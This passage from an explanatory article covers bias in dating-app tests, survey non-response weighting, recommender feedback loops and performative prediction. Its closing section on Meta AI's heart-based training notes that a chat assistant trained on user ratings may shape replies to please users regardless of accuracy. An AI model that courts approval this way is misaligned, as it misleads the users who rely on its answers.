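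Researchers call this interference. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, cite evidence that it can distort results by a factor of two or more. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) mentions tests of shared budgets in which the bias reached 230% of the effect.

Interference can also hide a real improvement. McMenamin, who helped run such tests at the dating site OkCupid, gives an example in *The pitfalls of A/B testing in social networks*. If OkCupid required half its users to write longer profiles, the other half would also have more interesting profiles to read. Both groups might be better off, and the test would find little difference between them.

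McMenamin solved this by assigning whole regions to the test. An algorithm divided the United States and Canada into 36 regions based on the number of messages between pairs of places, and about 95% of all interactions were between people in the same region. People therefore mostly compete with others who have the same version of the app. This design has much less statistical power, because people in the same region no longer count as independent cases.

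CoupLink tested its limit on popular users from 13 to 26 January 2026 by using the new system in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and keeping the old one in Kansai and Tokai. Sekiya and colleagues compared how outcomes changed in Kanto with how they changed in the other two regions. Women in Kanto received 0.26 more likes a day than expected from the comparison, but the changes in mutual likes and effective dates were too small to distinguish from chance, and messaging fell slightly if anything.

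When Sekiya and colleagues left out the most heavily liked 0.1% of daily records, effective dates and the chance of getting at least one mutual like both rose significantly. That suggests most users benefited, but it leaves out the people who lost attention under the new system. The study also had only one treated area and one comparison area, so an unrelated event around Tokyo in those two weeks could have affected the result. Sekiya and colleagues treat their significance tests as suggestive.

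The app can also randomise both sides, assigning men and women separately to treatment or control and applying the change only when a treated man sees a treated woman. Comparing the four combinations gives an estimate of the competition between groups. In a simplified market, Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that for small effects the standard calculation overestimates the benefit and their own underestimates it. Using both would give an operator a range containing the true effect, as long as its market resembled the model.

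### Feedback that arrives after the first date

Even a perfect two-week test can't show which couples will still be together in a year. *Learn to Match*, by Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026), introduces a simulated market, Learn2Match, for studying decisions when the quality of a match becomes clear only gradually. Their main example is workers and firms, though they mention dating too. The two sides interview each other, form matches and can break up at any time. An interview gives only a noisy impression. After *t* periods together, each side observes the other's true qualities multiplied by

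1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>),

plus some noise. This multiplier is 50% at the start, 73% after one period and 95% after three.

They compared two ways of choosing partners. The first, CA-ETC, tries every pairing on a schedule, then uses the results to find a stable matching, in which no two participants would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. It records how good a match is only once, when the match forms, much as We Met asks about a first date but not about later ones. The second, PPO, is a general method of learning by trial and error, and its agents could respond to what they learned during a match.

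PPO achieved a higher total payoff than CA-ETC in markets of 5 and 20 participants per side. Learning from later experience probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also did better when a single interview revealed almost everything. CA-ETC spends a lot of time on trial pairings, which reduce its payoff in either case.

PPO agents were worse at discovering who suited whom. They interviewed relatively few candidates and stayed with promising ones for long periods, so many pairs who might have done better together never met.

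## Recommender surveys: correcting for who answers

If neither person answers Hinge's survey, Hinge has very little information about their date. A video app has much more information about users who ignore its surveys, because it records what they watched, for how long and what they did next. It can use those records to estimate how likely each user was to answer, then give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. The method works only to the extent that the app's records explain why people don't answer.

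### Why clicks and watch time were not enough

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products a user sees, long learned mainly from clicks, likes and watch time. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SAQRec*, point out that a short-video app may record a click when a user watches for longer than a set time, even if the user disliked the video. A "like" button has no negative option, and people may press it because many others already have. In one week of records from a short-video platform, 29% of about 62,000 survey answers were negative.

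Facebook had a similar problem with Reels, its short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company's earlier rules for guessing users' interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules classed a video as a match, users agreed less than half the time.

Platforms can use surveys to ask users directly whether they are satisfied, but surveys produce very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that users answer fewer than 2% of these, so the company gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

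A model therefore has to predict the missing answers. Each training example consists of one answer and the data the app had at the time: the user's recent activity and favourite topics, the video's subject, age and popularity, and perhaps the device and time of day. A neural network learns which combinations go with high scores, so it can predict a score for any pairing of user and video that no survey has covered. The ranking system combines this prediction with others, such as the chance of a click, so any bias in the few answers affects the ranking of everything else.

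### More answers from satisfied users

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studies such a model in a large commercial recommender at Google. Users answered about 2% of the surveys, which asked them to rate an item they had recently consumed. Response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher. An unanswered survey has no score, so this comparison must use averages or predictions for groups of surveys, but the paper doesn't explain which.

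A low response rate makes such a pattern more harmful. If a share *r* of users answer, the average answer differs from the average for all users by

(1 − *r*) × (average among those who answer − average among those who don't).

At a 2% response rate, the survey's error is 98% of the gap between users who answer and users who don't. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes a survey inside an online product with an even lower response rate, about 0.6%. Both the response rate and the answers varied between groups of users.

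### Counting each answer more than once

Let *y* be the rating a user would give if they answered, and *p* its propensity, the chance of observing it. Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed rating 1/*p* times. A user with a one-in-ten chance of answering therefore stands for ten people, themselves and nine similar users who stayed silent. The user contributes *y*/*p* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the expected contribution is

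*p* × (*y*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *y*.

This is what the user would have contributed if everyone had answered. Adding up these contributions and dividing by the number of users gives an estimate of the true average that is correct on average, as long as nobody's propensity is zero.

In the two-tutor example, Tutor A's 100 students gave 36 satisfied answers and 1 dissatisfied one, an observed score of 97.3%. Dividing each count by its group's response rate, 40% for satisfied students and 10% for dissatisfied ones, gives 36/0.4 = 90 satisfied students and 1/0.1 = 10 dissatisfied ones, which restores the true score of 90%.

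A real tutoring service would not know those probabilities, but it could sometimes estimate them from its records. Suppose another tutor has 80 students who attend regularly and 20 who often miss lessons. Of the regular students, 30 reply that they are satisfied and 2 that they aren't. Of the others, 3 reply that they are satisfied and 1 that they aren't. The raw score is 33/36, or 92%. The reply rate is 40% among regular students and 20% among the others. Dividing each count by its group's reply rate gives an estimate of 30/0.4 + 3/0.2 = 90 satisfied students and 2/0.4 + 1/0.2 = 10 dissatisfied ones. This is correct if satisfied and dissatisfied students with the same attendance are equally likely to reply.

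### One network, two predictions

Google's system could use much more information than attendance. Christakopoulou and colleagues built a network with two outputs, one predicting the user's rating and the other the chance of a reply, *p*. Both used the same description of the user, item and situation. The reply output learned from every survey the system had shown, including those that users ignored. The rating output could learn only from answers. Training multiplied its error on each answer by 1/*p*, using the reply output's current estimate of *p*, so errors about users who rarely answer counted for more.

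Users ignored 98% of surveys, so there were few positive examples for training the reply output. Training went faster and gave better predictions when the researchers used equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled the predicted probabilities to match the real response rate.

The new model was more accurate than one that ignored response rates at predicting answers from people who had been unlikely to reply, and no less accurate for the rest. This is encouraging, but the test could only use answers that people had given, so it can't show how well the model predicts the opinions of people who never answer.

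In a live test, the new model significantly reduced what the paper calls non-satisfying engagement. The reduction was largest in the groups of users with the lowest response rates, below 0.84%, while non-satisfying engagement rose slightly in the group with the highest rates, from 2.6% to 4.8%. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the weighting worked. However, the researchers formed the groups by sorting browser cookies into random buckets, so some of the differences in response rate are probably due to chance. The paper also doesn't define its measure of dissatisfaction or give the size of the overall improvement.

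### When the weights cannot be learned

Suppose Tutor A's service records nothing that correlates with satisfaction. Its records show only that 37 of 100 students replied, so it estimates a propensity of 37% for everyone. The weighted counts are then 36/0.37 = 97.3 and 1/0.37 = 2.7, and the score is still 97.3%. A million more students wouldn't help, because students who didn't reply would still look like those who did in the records.

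Weighting by recorded features works only if, among people with the same features, those who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". Testing this assumption would require the missing answers. Without any assumption about the 63 silent students, Tutor A's true score could be anything from 36%, if they were all dissatisfied, to 99%, if they were all satisfied. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) takes a related approach to statistical tests, checking how well a result, such as one from a customer satisfaction survey, would withstand non-response.

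A small random sample in which nearly everyone answers can provide the missing information. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, combine such a sample with the ordinary ratings using Bayes' rule:

P(answers | satisfied) = P(satisfied | answers) × P(answers) / P(satisfied).

If the service phoned a random sample of Tutor A's students and found 90% satisfied, it could calculate that a satisfied student answers with probability (36/37 × 37/100)/0.9 = 40%. The same calculation gives 10% for dissatisfied students. The phone calls alone would give the average satisfaction, but knowing these propensities also lets the service use its much larger set of ordinary answers to train a model that predicts which student will like which tutor. This version can also go wrong, because it assumes that only satisfaction affects whether people answer.

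### Small propensities and unstable estimates

Even when the propensities are known exactly, the estimate can vary a great deal from one survey to the next. Tutor A has ten dissatisfied students, each with a 10% chance of answering. If none of them answers, which has a 35% chance, the weighted score is 100%. If exactly two answer, which has a 19% chance, they count as 20 dissatisfied students. The usual 36 satisfied answers count as 90, so the score is 90/110, or 82%.

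The problem gets worse as propensities fall. Each dissatisfied student adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance of the estimated number of dissatisfied students, which is 9 when *p* is 10% but 99 when *p* is 1%. A system with a 2% response rate will have many users whose propensity is well below 2%.

A common remedy, clipping, limits how large a weight can get. If the service caps each weight at 5, Tutor A's one dissatisfied answer stands for 5 students instead of 10, and the score is 90/95, or 94.7%. The clipped score is more stable, but clipping corrects only about a third of the error. Christakopoulou and colleagues set their limits at the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response. Users below the 25th percentile therefore got no more weight than a user exactly on it, although the survey is most likely to miss their opinions.

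### Ratings of items people chose for themselves

Schnabel and colleagues used the same weights to correct for a different kind of missing data, the ratings a user never gave because they didn't choose an item or the system didn't show it. The propensities are known exactly if the system picks what to show at random, with probabilities it sets itself, but an analyst has to estimate them if users choose. In both cases, every item needs some chance of being rated, and Tutor B no longer had one.

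Their test with film ratings shows that this gap can lead an operator to choose the worse model. They started with a complete table of ratings, partly filled in by a statistical model, and revealed 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the second made the same mistake with an equal number of four-star films. Across the whole table, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. Weighting the revealed ratings gave the correct figures, 0.102 and 0.026.

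They also tested the method on real ratings. About 15,400 Yahoo users had rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs. A model trained on the self-chosen songs had a mean squared error of 1.891 on the random ones, and weighting cut this to 0.989. In a second test, 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error only from 1.202 to 1.093 in this test.

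The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities for the songs. For the coats, they had only features such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. Better information about propensities may partly explain why weighting helped so much more with the songs, but the song data were also far larger.

### An A/B test can change who answers

The random groups in an A/B test are alike on average, but the people who answer a survey in each group may not be, because the new version may affect who answers. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated a test in which the new version had no effect on satisfaction. Among those who answered, satisfaction was still 7 percentage points higher with the new version.

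One trait made the simulated users more satisfied and, only under the new version, more likely to answer. A second trait made them less satisfied and, under both versions, less likely to answer. The new version therefore raised the response rate from 9% to 15%, with most of the extra replies coming from people who were already satisfied. This could happen in a real product if its keenest users liked a new feature and so stayed long enough to see the survey.

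Yildiz and colleagues ran 5,000 such tests, each with 10,000 users, and tried several corrections. In some analyses the corrections used the two traits themselves, and in others they used only distorted versions, which are closer to what a company would have. The true effect was zero, so any nonzero estimate was an error.

| Correction | Average error, exact traits | Median size of error, exact traits | Average error, distorted traits | Median size of error, distorted traits |
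|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 points | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Predicting the missing answers by regression | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Regression combined with weighting | −0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Regression was almost exactly right on average when it had the true traits, because its errors cancelled out. But a company runs its test only once, and a typical single estimate was wrong by 6 points. Adversarial balancing, which tries to find weights that make respondents hard to distinguish from the whole group, had the smallest typical error. Weighting by propensity barely helped, even with the true traits. In theory its error should disappear with enough data and accurate propensities, and the paper doesn't explain why it did so badly here.

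Weighting did much better on a narrower question, how the new version affected people who saw it and answered the survey. With the exact traits, its typical error was 1.9 points, about the same as a simple regression that adjusted for the traits. With distorted traits, the typical error rose to 3.1 points, but the average error was 33 points because some simulations produced estimates that were far off. Yildiz and colleagues suspect that extreme predicted propensities caused this. Schnabel and colleagues had found weighting better than no correction even with poor propensity estimates, but evidently that isn't always true.

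Comparing response rates between the two versions is an easy first check. A difference as large as 15% against 9% is a reason to doubt a rise in satisfaction. Equal rates don't rule out a change in who responds, since the new version could attract some respondents and put off just as many others.

### Surveys at Meta and Kuaishou in 2025 and 2026

Meta shows a survey to a random share of Reels sessions each day, asking how well a video matches the user's interests on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then trains a small model that uses the main ranking system's predictions as inputs. Meta gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos the model classes as a match still aren't. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey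 ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta doesn't report response rates for the two groups in that test, and it still lists bias in survey sampling and delivery as a problem to work on.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and showed the survey even after videos that users had skipped. To correct for non-response, they chose propensities that made the weighted respondents resemble the wider group in age, region, time on the platform and activity. This corrects for differences in those features, but not for differences in mood or opinion that the features don't capture.

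Answers to the new question raised the accuracy of predicting whether users came back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, didn't significantly improve on predictions from behaviour alone. In a 14-day live test, ranking with the new answers raised sessions per user by about 0.03% and cut "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish any longer-term value to users. Their question also changes the target from how good a video was to whether it will bring someone back, which is closer to what the company wants than to what a user might want.

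Researchers at Kuaishou have treated non-response in different ways. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a satisfaction model with inverse propensity weights and clipping, then used it to help train a recommender. Given 100 videos, of which the user had clicked one, the recommender put that video first 36.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% without the weights. The gain is small, and it is in predicting clicks, the signal that surveys were supposed to improve on.

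Li and colleagues focused on keeping the rare survey answers from being outweighed by the far more numerous clicks. Their questionnaire asks whether the user is satisfied with the video and offers "uncertain" as a third answer. A separate part of the network learns from the replies, and training pushes the main ranking towards the videos that users said they preferred. The training formulas do not weight the answers to correct for non-response. The questionnaire appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses people who leave sooner, some of whom presumably disliked what they saw.

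In a seven-day live test on two parts of the app, Kuaishou's measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and its measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. But Li and colleagues' Q-rate, which appears to be the share of questionnaires that got a positive or negative answer, rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. If so, the new system changed how many people answered as well as what they said, and some of the apparent gain in satisfaction may have come from a change in who answered. Watch time also rose, but that doesn't show whether the mix of respondents changed.

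*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses such questionnaire answers as an approximate ground truth for judging another ranking method. The answers probably reflect satisfaction better than clicks do, but a model that predicts them well may still be wrong about users who almost never answer.

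## Simulated recommenders: training on data the system produced

Weighting can correct one round of survey answers, but a recommender goes through many rounds of the feedback loop. After a few months, much of its training data is about items that earlier versions of it recommended. Someone who plays the song at the top of a list may love it or may just have seen it first, and a system that treats both cases the same will overestimate how much listeners like the song. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding.

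Measuring the effect of such a loop requires knowing what the same people would have chosen without the recommender, which no real platform can observe. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, add that outsiders rarely get access to company data and that live experiments tend to be short. Many researchers therefore use simulations. They specify the users' tastes, run the same community with and without the loop, and compare the results, which are only as realistic as the simulated users.

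### One lucky rating

A feedback loop can do damage even when the ratings are honest and complete. Suppose tutors D and E each satisfy 80% of their students, and every student answers the survey. Each tutor starts with one student, and D's is satisfied but E's isn't. Although the tutors are equally good, there is a 32% chance that only one of them satisfies their first student and so gets ahead.

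The software now sends every new student to the tutor with the higher average. D's first rating was positive, so D's average can never fall to zero, and E never gets another student. After 1,000 more students, D's average is about 80%, which is correct, while E's is still 0%, based on a single lesson.

Now suppose the software assigns a random 10% of students by coin toss and sends the rest to the leader. Even if D stays ahead throughout, E gets about 50 of the next 1,000 students and satisfies about 40 of them. E's average is then roughly 40/51, or 78%. The gap between D and E has shrunk from 100 points to about two, so chance can put E ahead. E may take the lead much sooner, because there is a 33% chance that its first five random students are all satisfied, which would raise its average to 83%.

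### A community of 100 simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round. Before choosing, users could judge on average 98% of an item's value to them. The platform had data only on their choices. Each user multiplied the value they could judge by a weight for the item's place in the list, *n*<sup>−0.8</sup> for the *n*th place, and chose the item with the highest result. A user therefore preferred the first item to the tenth unless the tenth looked more than six times as good. Ten new items arrived each round, and no user chose the same item twice.

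The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list:

- popularity, which gives everyone the same list
- content filtering, which matches items' attributes to a user's tastes
- matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from the pattern of everyone's choices
- social filtering, which uses the choices of a user's contacts
- random order
- an ideal recommender that knows each item's true value to each user.

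In one version of the simulation, the algorithms trained once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, and then made recommendations for another 50. In the other, they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90 on all the data collected so far.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each user with the one the system considered most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen (the Jaccard index). They compared the result with the overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should often end up with the same things. When the system was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal for every algorithm except random order, and it kept rising without a matching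 gain in value to users.

The users who lost the most value compared with the ideal generally had the most excess overlap with their neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the system represents their tastes poorly. A platform that counted choices would not have detected these losses, since every simulated user chose one item per round however bad the list was.

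### Interests that grow with exposure

Tastes in that community never changed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a user whose interests respond to what the system shows. In their simulation, the user has an interest score μ for each item and clicks on it with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−μ</sup>),

which is 50% at a score of 0, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. Take an item that grows on people. A click raises the score by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The average change each time the system shows the item is then δ(2*p* − 1), which is zero at a score of 0, 0.46δ at 1 and 0.76δ at 2. The more the user likes the item, the faster their interest grows. Below zero, the same arithmetic turns mild dislike into strong dislike.

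Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started. In weak degeneracy, the distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink again afterwards. In strong degeneracy, it eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it.

They prove that weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions for an item that the system keeps showing. Apart from a technical continuity condition, the result requires only a level of interest above which interest can always rise further and below which it can always fall further. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest has a maximum size and that, at extreme levels, interest moves further outwards on average by at least some fixed amount. The item that grows on people meets all these conditions.

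How quickly a user's interests become extreme depends on the recommender. Jiang and colleagues simulated a pool of 100 items, with five shown at each of 5,000 steps. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the five favourites pushed interests to extremes faster than two standard learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound, and random choice was slowest. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible click rate for each item and shows the items with the highest draws. Upper confidence bound tries every new item and gives a bonus to those with little data.

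An accurate model speeds up degeneration because it finds the items that the user is most likely to click. Those clicks strengthen the user's interest, which puts the same items at the top again. A poor model recommends other items more often. But adding a little noise to the perfectly informed system made degeneration faster, because the system chanced on items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the original favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration.

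In a fixed pool, even random choice eventually leads to degeneration, because the system has to keep returning to some of the items. If new items keep arriving, a system can limit how often it shows any one item. Random choice and upper confidence bound stopped degeneration when the pool grew with the square root of time, and Thompson sampling stopped it when the pool grew in proportion to time. The perfectly informed system never stopped it, because it kept showing its top-ranked items however many new ones arrived. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend combining continuous random exploration with a pool that grows at least in proportion to time.

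Clicks don't reveal this process, because the system that picked the items whose appeal grew fastest also collected the most clicks in the long run. Whether users are worse off depends on the interest, since they are probably harmed by a growing passion for gambling but not by one for chess.

### What exploration costs

Random choice doesn't harm the students of D and E, because the tutors are equally good. If E satisfied only 60% of students, sending 5% of them to E would leave one more student in every hundred dissatisfied. But if E satisfied 90% and had the same unlucky start, always picking the leader would leave ten more students in every hundred dissatisfied for as long as the service did so. With 10% random choice, E would eventually take the lead, and the number of extra dissatisfied students would fall to one in 200. The service could make fewer random choices as ratings accumulate,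 but it would then be slower to detect that a tutor had improved.

Exploration also tends to look worse in an ordinary A/B test than it is. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Showing people videos with less certain appeal often reduces their engagement at first. The benefit is a larger stock of videos identified as good, but this reaches the control group too, because both groups watch videos from the same pool. The same kind of interference affects tests on dating apps.

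Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. The treatment group's system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it had to compete without this help. In the treatment group, 119% more videos then got over 100 further positive responses within a week, and 54% more got over ten million within three months, so exploration was evidently finding future hits as well as videos of minor interest.

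To connect this with satisfaction, they reversed the experiment by hiding a random part of the pool from some users for four weeks. The number of users who had a satisfying visit each day fell, and the loss grew over time. In a separate six-week test, a ranking system that explored videos it was unsure about steadily increased the number of satisfied daily users. Both groups in that test shared one pool, so the gain probably came mostly from showing people different videos, not from enlarging the pool.

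The evidence is encouraging and comes from real users. But "satisfied" here means that a model predicted a good survey answer, so the experiments don't show whether exploration also improves anything the survey doesn't measure.

### Correcting for the system's own choices

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, offer a way to correct old data, which an operator can't go back and randomise. They start from a causal diagram in which recommendations affect which ratings come in, the ratings affect the system's estimate of users' tastes, and that estimate affects the next recommendations. The whole loop passes through the estimate. Given the estimate, the system's own rules determine the chance of recommending each item, so the operator can record that chance rather than guess it.

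Causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) gives more weight to ratings of items that the system was unlikely to recommend. This is inverse propensity weighting with an extra correction for systems that never recommend the same item to someone twice. In one test, each simulated user could receive any of 1,000 items, but each of the top 100 was ten times as likely to be recommended as each of the others. Those 100 items therefore received about 53% of recommendations at first. Counting ratings of the other 900 items ten times as heavily reduces the top 100's weighted share to 10%, which matches their share of all items.

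The method relies on three assumptions:

- Recommending an item to one user doesn't affect other ratings in the same round.
- A user would respond to an item in the same way whenever the system recommended it.
- Every item has had some chance of reaching every user at some point.

Dating apps break the first assumption because their users compete for the same partners. The second doesn't hold when users' interests shift, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues, unless the operator models the shift explicitly. The third is a problem for any system that always picks the leader. Tutor E had only one chance of being picked, so no weighting can extract more information than a single rating provides.

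In the test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen items from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier method. In two other simulations, CAFL was more accurate than a model with no correction but usually less accurate than a model trained on randomly chosen items. All the users were simulated, and the operator knew the recommendation probabilities exactly.

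### Offline tests favour the old system

Before launching a new recommender, a company usually tests it offline by hiding some of the recorded ratings and checking whether the new model gives high ranks to the items users liked. People mostly rated what the old system showed them, so the new model gets no credit for finding a good film that nobody had a chance to rate, and it can score well by imitating the old system.

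Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) show in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* that a few items can decide such a test. They compared two standard methods, Bayesian personalised ranking and weighted matrix factorisation, on about 200,000 film ratings. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test ratings | Bayesian personalised ranking | Weighted matrix factorisation |
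|---|---|---|
| All ratings (3,449 films) | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| 99% of ratings (3,445 films) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| 1% of ratings (4 very popular films) | 0.695 | 0.418 |

Four films reversed the result, but that doesn't prove the second method is better, since those films might matter a great deal to users. A fairer check needs ratings of randomly chosen items, which exist for the Yahoo songs and the simulated coat shop from the earlier work on weighting. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models by the ordinary offline test and again by their performance on random items. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.62 for songs and only 0.20 for coats.

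To correct for this, they score the models separately on items that the old system probably showed often and on the rest, then average the two scores, weighted by the number of ratings in each group. This raised the correlation to 0.71 for songs and 0.28 for coats. It did not significantly improve the comparison when they scored only the top ten or twenty songs, and the corrected test was still unreliable for coats. Showing a small number of items at random is therefore useful for choosing the next system as well as for training it.

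### When predictions change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change the predicted outcome, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing performative stability in 2020. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced would leave it unchanged.

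Suppose a tutoring service shows students a predicted satisfaction score, and their actual satisfaction is 60 points plus a quarter of the score they saw. The service first predicts 60 and observes 75. It retrains, predicts 75 and observes 78.75. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 80, where it matches the students' actual satisfaction. But showing students the prediction created 20 of those points, and they may have learned no more than before.

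If raising a prediction by one point raised satisfaction by a point or more, the scores would grow without limit. In general, retraining settles down when the model's influence on the data is small. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when the influence is large, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. But Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if the data contain some signal that doesn't depend on the model, retraining with a suitable penalty on complexity converges quickly to the direction of that signal, however strong the model's influence. In a simple linear model, the direction may be enough for ranking, because doubling every score doesn't change the order. However, if the stable signal in the ratings is students' liking for easy lessons, retraining will converge to that preference.

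Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, add that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicted and the wider population does the opposite. If a service's operators checked its predictions only on current users, they would then be very confident in a model that fails for new users.

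### How much depends on the invented users

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, changed one assumption in the model that Jiang and colleagues used and got a very different result. Random fluctuations in a user's interests did not stop the loop, but occasional loss of interest did. If a user has a chance *q* at each step of forgetting an interest completely and starting afresh, the average interest stays below

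(1/*q* − 1) × the average step.

With their average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of forgetting, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. Unlimited growth seems unlikely for most interests because real people get bored, but 62% is still above the 50% where an indifferent user starts.

Chaney and colleagues' result also depends on the baseline. When Krauth and colleagues recreated that community, a matrix factorisation model trained on its own recommendations made users' recommendations less alike than the same model trained on random data. Chaney and colleagues had instead compared their algorithms with an ideal recommender, so some of the excess overlap they found may come from the algorithms' crude descriptions of users rather than the loop. Their comparison of single and repeated training is more direct evidence of the loop's effect, but the version with repeated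 training also had fewer rounds without recommendations and more with them, which could account for part of the difference.

Barlacchi and colleagues tried to make their simulated users more realistic by basing them on Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retrained each month for two simulated years, and varied how often users followed the recommendations. Each user's consumption became less diverse over time at every setting, including the one where users ignored the recommender, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered came from their own past favourites, which probably narrowed their choices too.

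Effects on the whole community differed between the two datasets. When everyone followed the recommendations, three of the algorithms more than doubled the overlap between users in the Amazon purchase data, while the largest increase in the Last.fm listening data was about 15%. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also found that the effect on similarity depended on the algorithm, with some recommenders making users slightly less alike.

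Field experiments disagree as well. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week test on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. The test compared a personalised list of podcasts with a list of those popular among people of the same age, sex and country. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower with personalisation, and differences between people were 6% greater. An experiment by Lee and Hosanagar had found nearly the reverse, with individual variety unchanged or higher and variety across the whole group lower. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to different measures, algorithms and settings. Spotify didn't update its recommendations during the test, so the result shows the effect of personalisation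 without a feedback loop.

The evidence on political polarisation is just as mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large experiment by Guess and colleagues that found no short-term effect on political attitudes, and work by Ribeiro and colleagues in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. Both findings could be right, since people can come across extreme videos without changing their minds, and a short experiment would miss a change that takes years.

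## Meta AI and GPT-4o: chat assistants trained on user reactions

A marketplace or recommender chooses among things other people made, but a chat assistant writes the reply its user rates. Training on those ratings can therefore shape the reply itself to please the user, whether or not this makes it more accurate or useful.

### Hearts as a reward signal

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested them on real users. Only about 0.1% of replies normally got a heart. Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and people often gave one to close a conversation.

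Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users who gave hearts to a ten percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. They adjusted for the number of prompts each user sent that day, among other things, but enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and come back more.

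The training had three steps:

1. The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and oversampled hearts so that they made up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a small language model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart.
3. The chatbot's main model wrote four replies to a prompt. Training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

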